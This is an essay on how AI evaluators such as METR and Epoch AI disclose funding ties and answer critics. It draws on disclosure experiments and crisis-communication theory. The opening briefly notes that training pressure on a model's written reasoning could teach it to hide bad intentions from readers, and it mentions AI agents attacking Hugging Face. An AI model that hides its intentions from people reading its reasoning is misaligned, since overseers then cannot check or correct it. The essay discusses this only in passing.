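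METR also described how its questions had changed Anthropic's report. Anthropic had first indicated that its training put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. Such pressure could teach a model to hide bad intentions from anyone reading its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. This is evidence that METR's review did more than endorse the company's report. METR also disclosed the single interview, a reason for caution that readers would not otherwise have known about.

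### How disclosure affects the adviser

Disclosure can also change the behaviour of the person disclosing, sometimes for the worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked students to guess the value of the coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar closely gave them suggestions. Some advisers earned more if the student's guess was accurate, and others if it was high. Some of the students whose advisers earned more for high guesses learned about this incentive.

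Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 if the student did not know about the incentive, and about $24 if the student did. The students discounted the advice more when they knew, but not enough to offset the higher suggestions. Their average guess rose from about $17 to about $18, and their guesses became less accurate. Cain and colleagues offered two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, or they may feel freer to mislead people who have had fair warning.

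An evaluator could fall into the same habit if it believed that readers who knew about its donors could adjust for any bias themselves. However, METR has a reputation to protect, unlike a student who gives advice about coins for an afternoon. The effect also does not always appear. In a similar 2013 experiment, Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters found that disclosure changed neither the advisers' honesty nor how much people trusted them.

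The advisers in the coin experiment could not refuse the conflict of interest. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein (2014) gave advisers that choice, and more of them avoided the conflict when they would have to disclose it. This may be the best argument for making evaluators disclose their ties. METR can decline a grant or take an employee off an assessment, and it has more reason to do so if it would otherwise have to explain the conflict in public.

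### Admitting a conflict first

Lawyers call it "stealing thunder" when they reveal a damaging fact about their own client before the other side can. Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle tested this in 1993 by giving 257 students different versions of a criminal trial. In one version, the prosecutor revealed something damaging about the defendant. In another, the defence lawyer mentioned it first and the prosecutor repeated it. This significantly reduced the harm to the defendant, apparently because the jurors found the defence more credible. A second experiment, with 148 students and a civil case, had a similar result.

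In 2003, Lara Dolnik, Trevor Case and Williams found that the tactic stopped working when the opposing lawyer told the jurors that the defence had used it on them. A critic could likewise say that METR admits small conflicts to look honest about large ones.

The jurors in these experiments would have heard the damaging fact anyway, so the research supports admitting conflicts that critics will probably discover, such as a marriage or a donor's public shareholding. But the public might never learn of a private conversation about a job, and silence might have served METR's reputation better. METR's reason for disclosing the job talks has to be that readers need to know about them, even if they then trust the assessment less.

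An early admission might also draw attention to the evaluator, though the evidence is mixed. In 2003, Laura Arpan and Donnalyn Pompper found that when an organisation's spokespeople revealed a crisis themselves, journalists thought them more credible but were also more interested in the story. An-Sofie Claeys and colleagues reported in 2016 that people paid less attention to later bad publicity when the organisation had already disclosed the problem. An admission may therefore help to start a story but reduce interest in later coverage.

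Anthropic's announcement about Accenture produced a story of this kind. Anthropic disclosed that it would pay Accenture to evaluate it and added that pooled or government funding would be better. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported both facts, and The Next Web, a technology news site, put the admission in the headline. The coverage was unflattering but accurate, and readers learned of a better way to pay for evaluation.

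### Epoch AI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI learned that disclosing funding late damages trust after it introduced FrontierMath in November 2024. FrontierMath is a benchmark, a standard set of problems for comparing AI models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, more than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems. Epoch kept them secret because a model that had already seen the answers could score well without being good at mathematics.

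OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark, owned them, and had access to most of the solutions. Many of the contributing mathematicians did not know this. Epoch had told some of them that an AI company was paying, but it did not do so systematically and never named the company. The contributors had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch had instructed them not to discuss the problems by email, to prevent leaks.

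Epoch's contract barred it from announcing OpenAI's involvement without permission. Epoch asked for permission before the November launch, but received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved about 25 per cent of the problems, compared with about 2 per cent for earlier models. That day, a new version of Epoch's paper thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". Epoch did not yet explain who owned the problems or who could see them.

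The rest came out in January 2025, after a contractor on the project published *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* on LessWrong. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that the organisation had made a mistake. He wrote that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors, and refused to sign without it. He also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems.

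This did not satisfy everyone. Some readers wanted the agreement in writing, although one contributor doubted that anyone could check whether OpenAI kept it. Others pointed out that OpenAI could benefit without training on the problems. It could test many experimental models on them and keep whichever changes raised the score, while competitors could not. A few thought the concern exaggerated, and one argued that the benchmark's value in informing the public probably outweighed any help it gave OpenAI.

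Besiroglu's reply also caused some confusion. He mentioned a separate set of problems that OpenAI had not seen, but a reader found a Reddit comment by Epoch's lead mathematician saying that the set was still in development and that Epoch could not vouch for OpenAI's score until it had done its own test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that Epoch was finalising 50 problems for which OpenAI would see the questions but not the solutions.

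Epoch acknowledged in the clarification that the contract had never stopped it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring their work. It could therefore have given all of them a partial warning from the start, even if it could not name OpenAI. Because this fact made Epoch look worse, admitting it is a good sign that Epoch was trying to give a full account by then. But the account came in three instalments, the last two only after a public complaint.

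There is no survey of how much trust Epoch lost or regained, but commenters on LessWrong objected to different things. One reader objected only to the concealment, not to OpenAI's money or its access to the solutions. Another came to think that the access was serious and the late disclosure of funding relatively minor. Naming OpenAI as a funder in November would have answered much of the first reader's complaint. The second reader would also have needed to know the terms of the contract.

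Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to data before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. In April 2025, it published an independent test of the public version of o3, which solved about 10 per cent of the problems. This result was much less flattering to OpenAI, Epoch's sponsor, than the company's own. The difference is not evidence that OpenAI had cheated, because the company had tested a different version of the model, probably with more computing power, and the set of problems had changed.

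Epoch AI now publishes a list of its larger donations, nearly all with dates and amounts. A separate list covers its work with companies, including the original FrontierMath contract and two projects for OpenAI in 2026, one of them an audit of FrontierMath's data. Epoch has kept its commercial tie to OpenAI. Outsiders can now see that tie but not its size, because the company list gives no amounts. Epoch also discloses that it invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares as part of a diversified portfolio. The disclosure makes these investments easy to find, and METR's critics would no doubt object to them.

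### Critics who quote METR's disclosures

METR's experience was nearly the reverse of Epoch's. It had disclosed its staff's friendships and its shared office before Gyges wrote about them. Gyges quoted that disclosure near the start of the essay and told readers they could take METR's word for its close ties to Anthropic. The essay's most serious objection therefore began with METR's own disclosure, which Gyges thought understated the problem.

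Disclosing these ties did not make Gyges trust METR more, but it did let outsiders judge the ties for themselves. Gyges could quote METR accurately and argue about whether the ties were acceptable. METR did not have to apologise for hiding them, whereas Epoch had to defend both its arrangement with OpenAI and its silence about that arrangement.

Gyges also went further than the evidence, predicting that METR's employees at Anthropic would "mostly" be spending time with their own friends or their boss's friends. METR had said only that "some" of its staff had such ties. It gave no number, so readers could not tell how much Gyges was exaggerating.

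METR's disclosures vary from one report to the next. Its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report describes the non-disclosure agreement and Anthropic's right to review the text before publication, but it does not mention METR's social ties to Anthropic through friendships and the office.

A fact can also be public without reaching the people who need it. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Luke Hewitt, who consulted for OpenAI on the risk of AI persuasion and is listed as a contributor to its GPT-4o report. Hewitt later co-wrote a study for Transluce that evaluated GPT-4o. Bak-Coleman traced the connection through Hewitt's website and OpenAI's report. Few readers will look up every author of an evaluation, so the evaluation itself is the best place to disclose such ties.

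### Higher trust and better-founded trust

Disclosure can lower average trust and still leave readers better off. Suppose readers know nothing about two evaluators' ties and rate the trustworthiness of each at 60 out of 100. Both then disclose everything. The first has only trivial ties, and its rating rises to 75. The second lets its largest donor decide which findings to publish, and its rating falls to 25. Average trust drops from 60 to 50, but readers are no longer overrating the second evaluator by 35 points and underrating the first by 15.

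Most experiments on disclosure measure whether trust rises or falls without establishing how much trust the source deserves. If a study measured only average trust, a justified drop would look like a failure. *Equivalent user experience and improved community augmented meta-analyses knowledge* cites research by Gierth and Bromme suggesting that ordinary readers become more careful when they learn about a scientist's financial motives. It is harder to measure whether they become careful enough or too careful. *Characteristics of physicians receiving large payments from pharmaceutical companies* describes the evidence that disclosures help readers form their own opinions of a study as "scant".

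The coin experiment did have a correct answer, and disclosure made people's guesses worse. Researchers could test disclosure by AI evaluators in the same way. They could give participants reports on AI models with known flaws, including some reports by evaluators with a reason to hide those flaws. They could then see whether disclosing the evaluators' ties helped participants tell the accurate reports from the misleading ones.

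The two evaluators in the example also both disclosed everything. If only one evaluator discloses, readers may punish it for its honesty. In theory, readers should instead suspect that a silent evaluator has something worse to hide. Evaluators with minor conflicts would then disclose them to avoid this suspicion, until only those with the worst conflicts stayed silent. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this reasoning in an experiment published in 2021 and found that people were not suspicious enough of silence, so those with bad news could gain by withholding it.

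METR's openness may have made it easier to attack, since its critics have used facts that a more secretive evaluator would have kept to itself. Other evaluators could conclude that they should publish less. A shared list of specific questions would make it harder to leave facts out unnoticed, because readers spot a blank answer more easily than a missing sentence in a long report. AEF-1's checklist already works this way, but the gaps that Bak-Coleman found in it limit how well it can protect candid evaluators.

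## How a communications team can choose its answer

AEF-1's checklist covers what an evaluator should disclose in a report, but not how to respond when a critic uses the disclosure against it. No evaluator seems to have published an account of how it chose its response. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) commits Apollo's staff to describing their findings truthfully and directly, and explains how they handle conflicts of interest, but has no advice on answering critics. A communications team therefore has to borrow from guidance written for companies, governments and academics.

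### What professional guidance recommends

The communication scholar William Benoit set out image repair theory in a 1995 book, sorting responses to an accusation into five groups: denying the act, evading responsibility for it, making it seem less offensive, promising to correct it, and apologising. One way to make an act seem less offensive, which Benoit called transcendence, is to place it in a larger context. An evaluator does this if it answers a question about its donors by saying that it matters more whether anyone checks AI companies at all. That may well be true, but politicians and companies have used the same move so often that many people will suspect an evasion.

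W. Timothy Coombs, who studies crisis communication, objected that from case studies like Benoit's one can only speculate about which responses work. An attack on an evaluator's funding can be a crisis by Coombs's definition, which is a significant threat to an organisation's operations or reputation. The Institute for Public Relations uses this definition and applies it to nonprofits as well as companies.

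Coombs's situational crisis communication theory, which he based on experiments, matches the response to how much people blame the organisation. He recommends denying or refuting false rumours and critics' accusations of improper behaviour. If the organisation knowingly did wrong, he recommends an apology or compensation. People blame an organisation more if it has had similar trouble before, so it then has to concede more.

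Bass's remark that METR is on Anthropic's payroll counts as a rumour, and Gyges's complaint about donors with Anthropic shares counts as a challenge. The complaint would become an accusation of deliberate wrongdoing if someone showed that METR had knowingly hidden the tie, which nobody has. Coombs also warns against conceding too much, because people may take a dramatic response as a sign that the problem is worse than they thought. METR would therefore be unwise to apologise for using free tokens to test a company's models, since any evaluator has to run the models it tests.

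The theory is less helpful when a challenge is partly correct, because the evaluator cannot honestly refute all of it. Success in the theory also depends mainly on how well the organisation's reputation survives, and an evaluator could keep a good reputation it doesn't deserve. But Coombs puts the people a crisis could harm ahead of reputation, and for an evaluator they include readers who relied on its findings. If a donor's interests had affected an assessment, METR would have to correct the assessment before defending itself.

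In *RESIST 3*, a guide for British government communicators, Pamment writes that false claims often need no reply, because public opinion may correct itself and a reaction can amplify the claim. He gives an example of a system with three priority levels. At the low level, a claim has limited circulation. Staff follow the debate without intervening, but they still investigate and prepare a statement of the known facts in case they need it. At the medium level, a claim is trending online, hurts a department's reputation or a policy, and could do harm if nobody challenges it, so staff respond. The high level is for serious risks to the public.

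By these criteria, an accusation in an obscure newsletter would usually deserve no reply. The doubts about METR had probably reached the medium level by 18 September, when both the New York Post and Axios had covered them.

One of Pamment's examples shows that a vigorous reply can work well against a false claim. A story spread that people selling their own second-hand belongings online would have to pay tax on them. The British tax authority asked newspapers for corrections, updated its website, made a video and worked with influencers on platforms where it had no account. Its first post got more than a million views. But METR can't settle whether it is independent in the way the tax authority could settle who had to pay tax.

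Pamment's guide covers manipulated, false and misleading information, but he tells communicators not to treat opinion as misinformation, so Gyges's opinion that METR is too close to Anthropic would not count. The guide also has a category called malinformation, which is true information twisted to mislead. An evaluator under attack could easily apply that label to any unwelcome fact. METR would be especially unwise to describe its critics this way, since the Foundation for Freedom Online already compares AI safety experts to people it accuses of censorship.

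Advice for scientists under attack deals more fully with critics who may have a point. In a 2016 article in *Nature*, the psychologists Stephan Lewandowsky and Dorothy Bishop argued that engaging with critics is part of a scientist's job, but that scientists can ignore people who are abusive or who keep repeating a point after a rebuttal. By that standard, METR owed Gyges an answer about its donors and Bass an answer about the payroll, but it doesn't owe Bass a new answer each time he repeats the charge.

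*Notes on Scientific Communication* (METR, 2025) describes how METR presented a surprising and awkward finding, though not in response to an attack. In an experiment, experienced software developers had worked more slowly when they could use AI tools. METR considered leading with the developers' overestimate of how much AI helped them. The evidence for this was stronger, and many of METR's researchers thought that AI was advancing quickly, so they worried that people would read too much into the slowdown. But they decided that leaving the slowdown out of the headline would not do justice to a real result. They expected people to share the main chart without reading the paper, so they put as much context as they could into the chart's title and subtitle.

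The same reasoning applies to donors who have invested in Anthropic. That fact is unwelcome and easy to exaggerate, but a summary of METR's funding is incomplete without it. METR also tries to write the most accurate description it can at every length, from one sentence to a full report, because people with less information will otherwise write the short versions. It has done this for its free tokens, which its website mentions in the same sentence as its refusal of company money, although Axios reported only the refusal. Critics have written their own short descriptions of donors' shares because the website has no such sentence about them.

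### Seven possible answers

The table compares seven answers an evaluator could give to a charge about its funding.

| Answer | Does it meet the charge? | Does it return to the question of outside checks? | When does it look evasive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | No | No, though others can still discuss it | When the charge is true and widely known |
| Short factual correction | Only the false part | Seldom | When it corrects a weak charge and ignores a stronger one |
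| Full rebuttal | Yes, if it covers every serious point | Seldom, because most of it is about the evaluator | When it is long but omits the hardest point |
| Admission with a reform | Yes, if the reform reduces or exposes the tie | Only if other evaluators could adopt the reform | When the reform is vague or has no date |
| Rule for all evaluators | Partly, if it would bind the evaluator too | Yes | When it replaces an answer, or would cost the evaluator nothing |
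| Defence by unaffiliated people | Partly, because they know only the public facts | Often | When the defenders have ties they don't mention |
| Outside audit of the evaluator's conflicts | Yes, as far as the auditor can see the records | Not directly | When the evaluator keeps the results private |

Silence is easiest to defend when the facts are already public and easy to find. If a critic merely repeats that METR uses free tokens, METR can stay silent because that information is already on its website. It can't do the same when asked about each donor's share of its funding until it adds those shares to the website.

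A short correction can leave some criticisms unanswered. In Axios, Curi also mentioned an Anthropic employee who had recently left to work at METR, but neither of the METR answers she reported addressed that. A team can avoid looking selective by saying which criticisms it is not yet answering and when it will answer them.

A full rebuttal would have to cover the tokens, the RAND grant, the donors' shares, friendships and job moves. The more complete it is, the more of it is about METR. It therefore works best as a permanent Q&A page that journalists and legislators' staff can consult, rather than as a series of public arguments.

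METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". At the time, METR was open to donations from employees of AI companies, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. It now refuses such donations. The admission may not have led to the new rule, but together they are more convincing than a promise because METR gave up a source of money. An admission without a reform is less convincing. Gyges, for example, praised METR's candour about its social ties but was not reassured.

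The credibility of a proposed rule depends partly on whom it would hurt. Apollo Research generally asks the companies it works for to pay a fair market price. It refuses payment that depends on the result, takes no other grants or investments from those companies, and excludes staff with a financial interest in the company from the evaluation. If METR proposed a ban on evaluators accepting company money, the ban would reduce Apollo's income but not METR's. A rule about donors' shares would have the opposite effect. Either rule might be right, but METR would be more persuasive if it proposed the second, because that rule would constrain METR itself.

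A general rule is also justified because the problem extends beyond METR. Ten days before Bass's post, Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, which had investigated the Hugging Face attack, was running on a $36 million grant. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood, and Coefficient's next wave of money depended on AI companies' plans to sell shares to the public. Tech Policy Press lists other ties that a rule should cover, including regular contracts from a single AI company, shares held by the evaluator, and bonuses linked to an AI company's financial performance. Anthropic's conditions forbid evaluators from holding its shares but do not mention evaluators' donors.

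People with no ties to an evaluator could defend it more credibly than it can defend itself, but they are hard to find in such a small field. Rajiv Dattani, for example, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, which listed him as co-founder of an AI insurance company. Bak-Coleman identifies him as a member of METR's board and its former chief operating officer. Leaving out those ties hardly matters in a letter about evaluators in general, which gave affiliations only to identify people, but critics could easily use the same omission against METR if the letter were defending it. A team that invites others to speak for it should ask them to state their ties in the first line.

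The accounting firm that Gyges wanted METR to hire could read documents that METR can't publish, such as its grant agreements. It could find out whether a donor had any say over METR's research, or whether the RAND programme had to give its money to METR. But it couldn't tell whether METR's staff unconsciously go easy on Anthropic. METR would also be paying the firm that checked it, and critics dislike the same arrangement when Anthropic pays Accenture. METR could reduce that problem by letting one of its critics help choose the firm and by promising in advance to publish the report unedited. An audit would still take weeks or months, so it can't be the only answer to a charge that is already spreading.

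### Adding up gains and losses

Before publishing a reply, a team can turn the earlier comparison of trust gained and lost into a formula with four numbers:

- s is the number of people the reply reaches who already know the charge.
- g is the average trust each of them regains.
- n is the number of people who first learn of the charge from the reply.
- h is the average trust each of them loses.

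The reply is worth making if the total trust it restores among people who already know the charge is greater than the total trust lost among people who first learn of the charge from the reply. Suppose it reaches 10,000 people who know the charge, and each regains 4 points of trust on a 100-point scale. It also introduces the charge to 15,000 people, who each lose 2 points. The gain is 40,000 points and the loss is 30,000, for a net gain of 10,000. If the reply introduced the charge to 20,000 people instead, the net gain would be zero.

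The result depends heavily on g, which the team can only guess. If the reply restored 2 points per person instead of 4, the balance would be −10,000. The team could improve its guess by showing a draft to a few hundred people who have read the charge and comparing their trust with that of a similar group who have not seen the draft.

The total can also hide a mistake. Suppose the evaluator replied twice, first on the social network where the charge appeared and then in a television interview:

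| Reply | People who knew the charge | People new to the charge | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media thread | 8,000 | 3,000 | +26,000 |
| Television interview | 2,000 | 12,000 | −16,000 |
| Both | 10,000 | 15,000 | +10,000 |

The evaluator would have done better to stop after the thread. A team should therefore work out the balance for each channel separately.

The team should also exclude from n anyone who would soon have heard the charge anyway. If 9,000 of the 12,000 new viewers would have read about it in the next day's newspapers, the interview spreads the charge to only 3,000 more people. Its balance becomes 8,000 − 6,000, or +2,000, even before counting any benefit to the 9,000 from hearing the reply along with the charge. This is a reason to reply widely when a charge is spreading quickly, and otherwise to reply only where it appeared.

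### What the calculation leaves out

The formula measures trust in the evaluator but leaves out the topic shift. An interview about METR's donors could restore trust in METR but take the place of an interview about what Anthropic redacted. A statement on METR's website is much less likely to displace anything. The risk is greatest when the evaluator has a rare chance to talk about its findings. If Chris Painter had opened his Senate testimony on 30 September with a defence of METR's funding, he might have persuaded every senator in the room, but he would also have invited them to spend the hearing on METR rather than on the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

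The formula also gives everyone's trust equal weight. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 people who knew about the charge work for a committee drafting a law on outside evaluation. At 4 points each, they account for 80 of the 40,000 points gained, but they may decide whether evaluators get a legal right of access. A private letter answering the committee's questions in full would be well worth writing, even though it would barely affect the total.

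Journalists have room for only a sentence or two, and will check them against public records. AI companies want to protect their secrets, and might object if a reply revealed the terms of an evaluator's access. Donors may have given on the understanding that the evaluator would keep their names or the amounts private, so the team has to ask them before disclosing either. The team can word its answer differently for each audience as long as the facts stay the same. If METR told donors that their shares were harmless and told legislators that the same shares were a serious conflict of interest, somebody would eventually notice the contradiction.

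The formula's most serious omission is whether the charge is true. If it is, the 15,000 new people may be right to lower their ratings by 2 points. The formula also rewards replies that raise ratings higher than the facts justify. Suppose an accurate account of METR's funding would justify a rating of 55, and Bass's exaggerations have pushed a reader's rating down to 50. A reply that raises it to 54 leaves the reader better informed. One that raises it to 65 misleads the reader, but the formula scores it almost four times as high.

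A team should therefore find out whether the charge is true before it estimates the reach of a reply. If a true charge could reasonably change how people read the evaluator's findings, the evaluator has a duty to publish the facts regardless of that estimate, though it can choose how prominently. Adding the facts to its funding page and the affected reports would fulfil this duty without a press conference, and the team could send the link to anyone who asks. This is usually the best way to handle a true charge that few people have heard.

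### Two replies about donors' shares

The charge that METR's donors own Anthropic shares is harder to answer than the one about the payroll, because there is some truth in it. Here are two invented replies. One denies that the shares have any influence:

> "Donations pay for our work, and we accept no money from AI companies. Our donors have no say in what we study or conclude, and their investments do not influence our assessments."

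This answer is short and easy to quote, and it might reassure people who imagine donors editing METR's reports. But the part about AI companies responds to a different criticism and leaves out the free tokens. Donors often pay for particular projects, which gives them a say in what an organisation studies, so METR would have to check every grant agreement before writing the next sentence. The last sentence claims more than METR can know, because people are often unaware of their own biases and, as Bak-Coleman says, independence is "not something one self-asserts".

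The denial also misses the critics' point, since METR's future income could depend on Anthropic's success even if no donor ever called METR. And it is hard to reconcile with METR's statement that independent funding is part of how it ensures that its research is accurate. If the source of the money helps to make METR accurate, METR can't dismiss questions about the source as irrelevant.

A more extreme case suggests that such a denial can achieve little. In 2017, the tobacco company Philip Morris International promised about $80 million a year for 12 years to the new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. The foundation said its rules protected its independence, but the World Health Organization advised governments not to work with it. The conflict of interest was far stronger than METR's, since Philip Morris was the foundation's only funder and sold the product the foundation was studying, but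 rules against interference still didn't address the objection to who was paying.

The other reply concedes the tie and proposes a rule:

> "We assess Anthropic, and some of our donors have invested in it. Readers are entitled to take that into account. From 1 March, every assessment we publish will name any donor who provides more than 5 per cent of our income and owns shares in the company we are assessing. The law should require this of every evaluator, and should stop AI companies from dropping an evaluator for reporting bad news."

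This answer responds to the charge and commits METR to something outsiders can check. It turns to the question of outside checks only at the end, so the change of subject looks less like evasion. Before giving it, METR would have to ask its donors whether they still own the shares.

But the proposed rule has a large gap because it wouldn't identify investors who give through intermediaries. If METR's income were the $71 million in commitments it announced in August, the threshold would be about $3.6 million, and the $10 million from the RAND programme would exceed it. The rule would identify RAND, but not the investors whose money may have reached METR through it. It would also miss investors who give through pooled funds, such as those of Longview Philanthropy, which METR lists among its supporters. A better rule would require evaluators to ask each intermediary where its money came from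 and to report any that refused to answer.

Gyges might reply that disclosure is not enough, because METR would still have the conflict of interest. A stricter rule could limit the share of an evaluator's income that comes from investors in the companies it assesses, perhaps to 10 per cent. METR should propose such a limit only if it could find other donors to replace the lost income, or was willing to shrink.

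The concession is also easy to quote out of context. A journalist with room for one sentence will probably choose the opening, and the headline will be that METR admits its donors invested in Anthropic. METR handled the same problem with its chart by putting the context where people could not cut it off. It could do the same here by joining the admission to the reform in one sentence: "Some of our donors have invested in Anthropic, so from 1 March our assessments will show how much they give us." A journalist may still leave out the proposal for a law, so METR could publish that separately, with draft wording that a legislator could use without mentioning METR's donors.
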